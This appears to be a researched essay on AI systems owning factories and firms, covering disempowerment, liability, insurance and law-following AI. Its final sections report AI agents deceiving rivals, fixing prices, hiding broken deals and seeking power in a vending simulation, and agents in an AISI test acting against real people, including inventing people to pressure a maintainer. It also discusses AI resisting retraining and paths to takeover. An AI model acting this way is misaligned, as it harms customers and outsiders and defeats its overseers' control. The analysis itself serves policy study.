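Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who see what is happening, organise and fight back. Events in 2026 partly support this objection. Tennessee became the fourth state to exclude AI from legal personhood, and Argentine manufacturers and campaigners both opposed the automated company. But most of this resistance has so far been about legal status, and it has hardly affected the everyday delegation of decisions to AI on which the slower route depends.

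Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI ownership of assets among the possible remedies, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries without the limit could become richer and more powerful.

### Could people live off their shares?

Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning the machines would keep people in charge, which challenges the more hopeful view that they will live well on the profits even if they no longer work. European aristocrats owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution, but it was mainly land. Newcomers built the factories and railways, and within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had lost most of its power.

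Millidge argues that the same would happen to people if even 1% of new wealth went to AI systems in each round of growth, because the losses would compound. The speed of the decline depends heavily on how much people lose each round. If they lost 1% of their share each round, they would have about 90% of it left after ten rounds, and it would take 69 rounds to halve. If they lost half each round, they would have about 3% left after five. Millidge thinks incumbents in today's economy probably keep less than half of the new value, which would make the decline fast.

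But wealth can pass to AI systems only if they have some way to hold it. The industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were legal persons and could own their mills. Where AI systems cannot own anything, money that one investor fails to capture goes to another person or company. Allowing ownerless companies or giving AI systems the right to own property would remove that barrier.

Millidge's point about managers applies even without such a change in the law. Shareholders know much less about a company than the people who run it, and AI managers could be faster and better informed than any human executive. People might lose practical control of companies long before they lost their shares in them.

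One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, though others replied that this counts only the families that survived. Another argued that if AI systems reliably served their owners, people would probably keep most of the capital, because the AI systems managing it would be working for them. The second objection is more important because, if it is right, the outcome depends on how well AI systems follow their owners' wishes.

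Not all economists assume that property rights would protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider a future where competition from AI makes necessities unaffordable and leaves people too weak to defend their property.

### What title adds to control

Most of the chain could happen while a human or a company held title. Comparing Ana's LLC with an AI system that owned the same machine shop in its own name shows what title itself would change.

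| | Ana's LLC owns the shop and an agent runs it | The AI system owns the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Police and courts | Protect the machines for the company, even against the agent | Protect the machines for the AI system, even against Ana |
| Credit | The company pledges the machines | The AI system pledges them |
| Contracts with strangers | The company can sue and be sued | The AI system can sue and be sued |
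| Compensation if the state takes the machines | Goes to the company | Goes to the AI system |
| Registration | Shows the company, and perhaps not the agent | Shows the AI system |
| Taxation | The company pays | The AI system pays |
| Inspection | Officials deal with the company | Officials deal with the AI system |
| Seizure for debts or fines | The company loses the machines | The AI system loses the machines |

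Credit can speed up growth. If the shop earns 20% a year on its machines and pays for half of them with loans at 8%, the owner's stake grows by 32% a year and doubles in two and a half years instead of nearly four. But Ana's company can already borrow and make contracts with strangers, and her agent can do both on the company's behalf.

The larger change is whom the police and courts would help. Today, if Ana locks her agent out of the shop, the law supports her. If the agent owned the mills and she cut off their power, it could sue her, and the police might remove her from the building.

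Taking back factories that AI systems legally own could be expensive for a government. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If Congress seized AI-owned factories worth $100 billion as a precaution, a court might order the government to pay the AI systems that amount, which they could spend on machinery in another country. The government usually doesn't have to pay when it confiscates property as punishment for a crime. To avoid paying compensation in other cases, legislators could include a term in any grant of title that lets the government revoke it for safety reasons without payment.

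Supporters of AI ownership can point to the lower half of the table and argue, as Milei does for registered companies, that officials could more easily keep track of AI systems that owned machines openly. But an annual return would go out of date quickly. A fleet that doubled every year would be twice the size reported in its last return by the time the next one was due.

But companies already have to register, pay tax and admit inspectors. A law could require every AI-run company to declare what runs it, without giving the AI system any property. Argentina's bill would make companies declare this by putting "Automated" in their names.

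An AI owner could also use its rights to weaken the rules that restrain it. *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy* argues that an ambitious AI would find it easier to change the law than to fight. Harari gives a similar warning about AI-run companies, though a company usually has human owners who can object to its lobbying. Registration and taxes would restrain a rich AI owner only as long as it could not persuade legislators to drop them.

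### Would an AI that could take over need title?

Legal ownership works only while courts and police enforce it. An AI system strong enough to defeat the police could keep its factories without legally owning them, and a legislature could cancel a weaker system's ownership rights. Legal ownership would make no difference in either case, and a ban on it would stop only the AI systems that obey the law. One reader of Millidge's essay similarly argued that a very powerful AI would probably abolish a property system it disliked.

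This reply is persuasive about the moment of a takeover, but it leaves out the years before. An AI system too weak to defy the police could still grow while they protected its property. If its 100,000 robots doubled every year, it would have 3.2 million after five years. A legislature could still cancel its ownership then, but opposition would have had time to form, making a ban harder than it would have been earlier. Legal ownership matters most for a system that cannot yet take over, because it makes it harder for people to act while they still can. Salib and Goldstein would answer that ownership gives such a system a reason to keep the peace, but that argument is weaker for factories that would help it win a war.

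The reply also shows a limit of exclusion laws. Ana's company could grow under the same police protection while an agent made every decision and reinvested with her standing permission. A ban on AI ownership preserves her right to stop it, but she has to notice the danger and act in time. If the company's robots doubled every year and she hesitated for three years, she would have eight times as many to shut down.

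## Who pays and who is punished when an AI-run factory does harm?

Few AI-run factories would grow large enough to threaten a government, but any of them could hurt somebody. Suppose a pressure vessel bursts in a chemical plant run by an AI agent and injures people in the street outside. A lawsuit could compensate them, and the prospect of one might have made the plant's owner more careful. A judgment or conviction would also assign blame, which victims often want even after an insurer has paid their bills.

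An AI system that owned a factory in its own name could compensate people as well as any other owner, provided it had enough money or insurance and a court could reach it. Deterring it would be harder, because it would have to value what it stood to lose. Assigning blame would be hardest. An AI system, like a company, cannot feel shame, but a company has directors who can, and a court can name them. If no human owned or managed the factory, the only people left to blame would be those who built the AI system or put it in charge, and they might have done nothing obviously wrong.

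*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of staff, gives them initial instructions and leaves them unsupervised. The agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and it might be hard to hold the founder liable. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that it could be unjust to hold people fully responsible when an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocent order. That is a good reason not to imprison the founder, but a weaker reason to spare the founder's business from damages, because employers already pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, even when the employer is not at fault.

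### The judgment-proof problem

A business that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why with a simple model. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose an accident at the chemical plant would do $20 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Better maintenance costing $0.3 million a year would reduce that chance to 5%. The table shows the average yearly cost of accidents, first for society and then for companies of different sizes that must pay for any accident they cause.

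| | Without care | With care | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Payments by a company with $5m | $0.5m | $0.25m | $0.25m |
| Payments by a company with $6m | $0.6m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Payments by a company with $20m | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |

The maintenance is clearly worthwhile for society, which gains $1.0 million for $0.3 million. But the company with $5 million would save only $0.25 million, so it skips the maintenance. In general, a company with assets A, up to the full $20 million, takes care if

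(0.10 − 0.05) × A ≥ $0.3m, which means A ≥ $6m.

Shavell treats care as effort rather than spending. If the company paid for the maintenance out of the same assets, the threshold would fall slightly, to $5.7 million, because the company might have lost that money anyway.

An owner stands to lose only the money left after secured lenders have taken their share. One with $30 million of machinery and $26 million of secured loans has only $4 million at stake, so it would skip the maintenance too.

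The company may also run a plant that ought to close. Suppose the plant earns $0.8 million a year before the costs of maintenance and accidents. Even if it is run carefully, those costs to society are $1.3 million a year, so it does more harm than good. The company with $5 million expects to pay only $0.5 million, so it keeps the plant open.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The smaller company would then spend $0.3 million on maintenance to avoid its whole expected payment of $0.5 million, and the threshold would fall to $3 million. But people hurt in the accidents that still happened would get nothing from the company. The rule also works only if a court can tell whether the company took reasonable care, which could be difficult if an AI agent changed the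 plant's settings every few minutes.

A company with human managers has the same financial incentives, but its managers may also fear prison or have friends who live near the plant. An AI agent that considers only the company's money would follow those incentives more closely.

### Capital, insurance, bonds and owners

Lawmakers could change these incentives in several ways. The next table applies each one to the company with $5 million, assuming strict liability and no secured debts.

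| Rule | Does the plant take care? | What victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No | $5m |
| Minimum capital of $6m | Yes, but only just | $6m |
| Compulsory $20m insurance, and the insurer can check for care | Yes | $20m |
| Compulsory $20m insurance, and the insurer cannot check | No | $20m |
| A bond of $1m in new money from the owner | Yes, but only just | $6m |
| Liability for an owner who controls the plant and has $15m | Yes | $20m |

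A minimum of $6 million would prevent the carelessness but leave $14 million of harm uncompensated. A minimum of $20 million would solve both problems but exclude companies that could easily afford the average cost of accidents. Shavell (2005) makes the same objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The right figure also depends on the process, so Delaware could not protect people near every kind of AIC with one modest minimum.

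Compulsory insurance would pay victims in full, but it would encourage maintenance only if the insurer could check that it was done. A fair premium would be $2.0 million for a careless plant and $1.0 million for a careful one, so a company whose maintenance can be checked saves $1.0 million by spending $0.3 million. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way and the company has no reason to spend anything on maintenance. Insurance could then make some plants more dangerous. A company with $8 million would do the maintenance if uninsured, because it would save $0.4 million, but might stop once an insurer covered everything.

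Even in that case, the premium would make owners pay the full average cost of running the plant. The plant that earned $0.8 million could not afford the premium and would close.

A bond is money that a company sets aside with a bank or court, or that a bank guarantees, to pay future claims. If the company took the $1 million from its existing $5 million, it would have no more to lose than before. The bond would still help victims, because neither the owner nor another creditor could take that money first. To make the company more careful, somebody would have to add new money.

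Making the owner liable works if the owner has money and can influence the plant. Ana could order the maintenance or replace an agent that refused to do it. The rule would change nothing if the owner were an empty shell company or if the company had no owner. Delaware's draft leaves unclear how much of such losses an AIC's member must cover.

Safety inspectors could require the maintenance, whatever the company's assets. That would reduce the danger, but the company with $5 million would pay $0.55 million a year for maintenance and accidents, so it would still run the plant that ought to close. Shavell thinks a combination of policies would be best because each has weaknesses. For a hazardous factory, it makes sense to combine inspections with insurance for the full harm, because inspectors can require precautions that an insurer cannot check, but finding an insurer is difficult.

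### What insurers will cover in 2026

Most insurance for AI risks is still "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes them. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall into this category (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Hindustan Times). If a robot injured a visitor to Ana's shop, her company's general liability policy might well pay.

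Insurers have begun to prepare exclusions for AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has written optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains that the broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury.

Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, had found 4,078 state-level filing records for AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These are records of filings, not of policies or insurers, so an insurer that filed the same form in thirty states would presumably produce thirty records. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, adds that insurers often file a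 form just to have the option of using it. The count is therefore better evidence of what insurers are worried about than of how many factories have lost their cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the use of AI exclusions to date as limited.

Verisk's definition of generative AI covers systems trained on data that can create "content or responses", including computer code. It would probably include an AI agent that wrote new code for a factory's robot arm, but not an arm that repeats a fixed program. The exclusion applies to any injury "arising out of" generative AI. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is also considering separate exclusions for AI agents.

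Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, opposes the trend toward AI exclusions in insurance policies. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). The head of its brokerage arm told insurers in an October letter that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Marsh represents the buyers, so it has a commercial reason to object, but its threat could also make insurers hesitate to impose them.

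Some insurers now sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which would be enough for the plant in the example but far too little for a large AI developer. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, due on 1 January 2027, for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. It may cover injury and property damage. But Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. Both restrictions could rule out cover for a factory agent that learned a new process.

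Older types of insurance policy can also have gaps. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the business. If an AI agent did the damage on its own and no human made a mistake, the insurer might refuse to pay.

Insurers also worry about many customers having accidents at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that AI agents depend on a few underlying models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 plants like the one in the example, each with a 5% chance of an accident each year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 a year, costing $1 billion in total, and will rarely see more than 70. If all the plants use the same model and a faulty update can make every vessel fail, a bad year could cost $20 billion. GovAI thinks cover with limits in the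 billions is possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

Insurers could in principle improve safety as well as pay claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how lower premiums can lead companies to adopt safer practices, which then become standard. Several AI insurers already test a customer's system in simulations before covering it. But the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that in cybersecurity, arguably a similar field, insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much. An insurer can inspect a factory's valves and guards more easily than it can judge a company's passwords, but it may still find it hard to predict what the AI agent will do with that equipment.

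### Can a fine deter an AI agent?

If a company has a human owner, a fine can work even if it doesn't deter the AI agent itself. The owner would lose money, so she would have a reason to give the agent stricter instructions or replace it. If the company had no owner, or an AI system owned it, the penalty would have to influence the AI system itself.

An agent trained to maximise profit might respond quite reliably to fines, since they reduce profit. But it might also treat a fine as a price. Suppose skipping maintenance saves $0.3 million and inspectors catch one offence in twenty. The fine would have to exceed $6 million to make skipping maintenance unprofitable on average, and a company with $5 million cannot pay that much. If inspectors caught one offence in ten, a fine just above $3 million would be enough. More inspections can therefore partly make up for an owner's lack of money.

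Fines would work less well on an AI agent with a goal other than making money. If its goal were to produce as many valves as possible, a fine might not deter it unless the loss of cash reduced production. Seizing its machines would deter it more, although losing one factory may not matter much to an agent whose copies run fifty others.

Dissolving the company is the largest financial penalty, but an agent that expected to lose everything would have no financial reason to avoid further offences. It might transfer the remaining cash abroad or run the machines past their safe limits to fill a last order. Officials would be wise to secure the site and freeze the accounts before telling the agent that the company is about to close.

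### What could replace prison

Shavell suggests that the fear of prison can restrain people whose assets are too small for damages to deter them. An AI agent may have no such fear, as Harari warned in the debate about Argentina's bill.

Prison also keeps dangerous people away from potential victims. With an AI agent, officials have a fairly good substitute, since they can cut its access to the machines or order the company to switch it off. If the fault lies in the underlying model, they may have to suspend the model in every factory that uses it, much as aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft after a crash. The risk of suspension would give the developer a strong commercial reason to prevent accidents, but a suspension would also stop production at many companies that had done nothing wrong.

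Retraining an AI agent might correct its fault, which prison often fails to do for people. But the threat of retraining would be a poor deterrent, because an agent that wanted to keep its current goals would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

None of this would satisfy people who want to see somebody condemned. That would require a human with a defined duty, like the official who certifies a large American plant's air pollution reports and can go to prison for knowingly lying. A similar official could certify that an AI-run plant had done its maintenance and that its emergency stop worked. The official would need the power to stop the plant, since otherwise the company could pay somebody to take the blame.

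### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed that the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including responsibility for any damage they caused, according to The Irish Times' *Web Log*. In February 2017, Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which asked the European Commission to consider the idea as a long-term option. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

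Critics objected that robots were tools. According to one statement quoted by Out-Law News, electronic personality would tear down "the boundaries between man and machine". In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the proposal. They argued that the proposal overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that robots could not be legal persons in the way companies are, because humans represent and direct companies. The second argument also applies to ownerless companies.

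Under the proposal, a robot that owned nothing could not have paid for damage it was liable for unless somebody gave it money or insured it. Insurance or a compensation fund could pay victims without making the robot a legal person.

The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, and asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. In 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU instead used the AI Act to put duties on the companies that make and use AI, and separately extended manufacturers' liability for defective products to software.

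### Duties without property

The law could also impose duties on AI systems without letting them own anything. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating capable AI agents as "legal actors", meaning that the law would recognise an agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it any rights. The paper compares such an agent to a knife that could sense it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade, which the law could reasonably require it to do.

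For example, if Ana told her agent to run the robot arm with its safety fence removed, the agent would have to refuse. It would also not be allowed to break the law on its own initiative to meet a production target. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without such limits "AI henchmen."

The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues would keep humans responsible. Lawmakers could require developers to take reasonable care to make their agents law-following, or hold companies strictly liable if they supply agents that are not. Liability after an accident might be too weak, because illegal behaviour can be hard to detect, its effects hard to prove, and the company too poor to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require some agents to pass a test before use. They are most confident about requiring this in government and less sure about private companies. An agent running a chemical plant seems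 a good candidate, since testing it could prevent harm that paying damages could not undo.

Many offences require intent or knowledge, which AI systems may not have in the human sense. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, and that a court could look for one without deciding whether the agent was conscious. If an agent repeatedly disabled an alarm to keep the production line moving, that pattern would be fairly good evidence of intent.

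Making an agent follow the law reliably is a harder problem. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that developers train advanced AI systems instead of programming them with fixed rules, so they cannot build in obedience the way they could build a speed limit into a machine. Testing an agent before deployment therefore would not guarantee how it would behave in the factory.

The agent's reason for obeying the law also matters. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) distinguishes an AI system that accepts the law as a standard for its actions from one that only tries to avoid penalties. The second kind would skip the maintenance whenever inspectors were unlikely to notice. The paper also warns that laws written for humans may permit actions that become harmful when an AI system does them at superhuman speed or scale.

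Obeying the law too strictly could also cause problems. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. An agent that shut down the plant over every late form would be expensive, and its owner might be tempted to switch to a less scrupulous one. Developers would have to decide how strictly the agent should apply each rule, and whether it should follow the rule's wording or its purpose.

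Duties without rights may also be hard to maintain. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the troubling historical example, and that people might be strongly tempted to give AI agents rights once the agents became important to the economy. Lawmakers who chose duties without rights to avoid AI ownership might therefore only postpone the question of whether to allow it.

The duties would not cover the cost of accidents either. A plant that complied with every rule and was fully maintained would still have a 5% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, and an agent that owned nothing could not pay any of it. The victims would need an owner with money or an insurer to compensate them.

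## How AI systems have behaved when given businesses and machines to run

An insurer or lender would want to know how AI agents have treated property before trusting one with a factory. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses and studies what goes wrong. These experiments are partly meant as publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Andon's San Francisco shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. Still, both companies have published many results that make their agents look foolish.

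Four of the trials involved real goods and real customers. A company held title to everything in all of them.

| Trial | Model | What the agent could spend | Who held title | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A small balance, through Andon Labs | Anthropic or Andon Labs | A loss |
| Office shops, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Nothing without human approval | Anthropic or Andon Labs | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
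| San Francisco shop, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Up to $100,000, with a company card | Andon Labs | Losing money in September |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Google Gemini | A budget of $21,000 | Andon Labs | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by mid-May |

### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Its instructions described it as the "owner" of a vending machine and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It legally owned nothing and could not send real emails. Its orders went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent and charged it by the hour for restocking.

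The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The largest loss came from metal cubes that it bought for staff and sold below cost. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

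Claudius also spent part of two days claiming to be human. It promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team when staff objected. Anthropic could not work out what started the episode or how the agent recovered. An insurer would probably worry more about this than about the discounts, because nobody can estimate how often an unexplained fault will return.

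By August 2025, Andon Labs had several agents running small businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

In the second phase, results improved with newer models and better tools, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and compare suppliers in a web browser, although a person still had to approve every purchase. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. It was still tiny. One internal message showed $2,649 of revenue towards a quarterly target of $15,000. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

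Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. This is a reason to doubt any arrangement that makes one AI-run company responsible for another, a possibility that the August announcement in Argentina's Senate seemed to leave open.

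Both agents also overlooked laws that applied to their deals. They agreed to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for delivery months later, and backed out when an employee told them that a 1958 statute bans onion futures. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered somebody a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Staff then used an invented vote to convince it that an employee named Mihir had become chief executive, and the people running the trial had to take back control. The same trick might convince the agent in Ana's machine shop that she had sold the company.

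The customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, so the losses were probably larger than ordinary shoppers would cause. Equally determined reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a later installation into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But a factory with valuable metal and a line of credit would attract fraudsters, who would try harder than either group.

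### A shop and a café on the high street

The 2026 trials gave agents more money and fewer restrictions. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Andon Labs had therefore committed to $270,000 in rent, far more than the agent's budget.

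SFist (2026) reported that Luna stocked and staffed the shop, which it called Andon Market, but failed to schedule anybody to work on opening day. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff. This became important in August, when Luna decided to fire one of them, as Barmann describes. Any wrongful dismissal claim would be against the company, which could pay.

It is hard to tell how much of the work the agent does alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and schedules, and consulting "the Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and a log of every human intervention would be much better.

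In late April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) described the shop as reportedly profitable, but in September Slashdot linked to a visitor's account whose headline said it was losing money fast. The later report is the better guide because it came after five months of trading.

The café in Stockholm opened on 18 April with an agent called Mona in charge. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured permits for outdoor seating. It also filed the paperwork for food licensing and tax registration, according to Business Today. Andon Labs signed this lease too, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Ana's agent would take many of the same steps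 to open a machine shop, so the café is fairly good evidence that agents can already handle the administrative part of running physical premises when a company backs them.

Mona was much worse at managing supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, writes that it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. An Andon Labs employee blamed the repeat orders on the model's limited memory, which could make it forget what it had already bought. The baristas caught the egg mistake because they knew how to cook, but an automated factory with few staff might have nobody to catch a similar mistake with a furnace.

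By mid-May, the café had spent about three times its sales revenue, though some of that went on setup. Two headlines published within four days of each other described the café very differently, one as booming and the other as being driven out of business by the agent. A few weeks of sales were not enough to show which was right, and with only one café, nobody can separate the effect of the agent's decisions from the effects of a quiet street and a small sign.

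Mona also works in cycles of about half an hour and is inactive in between. That is fast enough for ordering bread, but too slow for controlling a robot arm, which can injure someone in a second. An agent on this schedule could plan a factory's production, but faster software and fixed safety equipment would have to control the machines.

Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, told an audience that agents do better with simpler operations (Fortune, 2026). Vending machines suit them best, while a café or shop involves contractors, staff and city regulators. A factory involves all of these too. Petersson also joked that coffee makers do not take instructions from software. Since software can run computer-controlled mills, a machine shop might suit an agent better than a café in that respect.

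### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulations, because a real shop is expensive to run and a test there can't be repeated under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

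In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 running a simulated vending machine, and that Gemini 3 Pro had reached just under $5,500. In a competitive version that summer, three agents ran rival machines and could email each other. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. The two versions are not directly comparable, but every score is below a fifth of the human estimate. Newer models may well do better.

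How the agents made their money matters more for trust. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a restricted model called Mythos Preview. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better and fixed prices less often, but also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models, and argues that models find ways to justify bad behaviour to themselves when their training rewards it. If better behaviour usually lowers profits, owners who choose agents by profit will tend to choose the less honest ones. Opus 4.8 alone cannot establish that pattern, but its results give buyers a reason to ask for more than a profit figure.

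According to TechFeed's summary of a TechCrunch report, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in the summer test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After dropping one deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't disclose this for a week while both competitors undercut the other machine's prices. It also started wholesaling without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

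The wholesaling is the result most relevant to physical capital. The agent used its control of supplies to gain influence over businesses it did not run. An agent in charge of a factory that made essential parts could try the same with its customers, and no rule about ownership would stop it. Competition law might, since such an agreement between real companies could be illegal, but somebody would have to notice it first.

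Anthropic had reported days earlier that Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic used standard audits and Andon Labs rewarded the models only for making money. The models may also have treated the simulation as a game. Petersson replies that nobody has shown that AI models can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

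### Models in charge of robots

Trials in which a language model runs a shop don't show whether it can handle a moving machine. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team had help from Claude Opus 4.1. Before the experiment, the researchers had the model try the job alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. During the experiment, a runaway robot dog almost hit one of the teams.

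Ten months later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did most of the work without a human team. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compared it with the two human teams on the four programming tasks that both teams had finished.

| | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

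Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, so a safety inspector would have less to read. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved each command, so the model never had unsupervised control. The model could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball in roughly the right direction, but it could not correct small errors quickly enough to fetch it.

People also outscored models on Butter-Bench, a 2025 Andon Labs test in which models direct a small robot through household errands such as delivering butter. People averaged 95% and the best model 40%. IntuitionLabs names spatial reasoning and coordinating several steps as the models' main weaknesses. The models tested are now old, and Opus 4.7's progress with the robot dog suggests that their scores may be a poor guide to what current models can do.

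Setting up a robot therefore seems to be much easier for these models than steering it moment by moment. Factory work needs less steering than the beach-ball task, because most industrial robots repeat programmed movements inside a fence. Integrators now do the work that the models did quickly, which is connecting sensors and writing control programs. If an agent can reprogram a robot in ten minutes, it could make several changes in a morning that count as substantial modifications under EU machinery law, each needing a new risk assessment. Whoever ran the factory would have to hold back each change until somebody had assessed it.

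### Agents that worked around restrictions

The shops and robots mostly show what agents do badly. In two sets of incidents in 2026, capable agents did things nobody had authorised, which is more worrying for an owner.

The first incident began in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

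In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it often did in such tests, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also contained an error that made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI thinks the error encouraged the agents to break the rules, but it does not fully explain why they did, because some broke them even when they had the instructions they needed.

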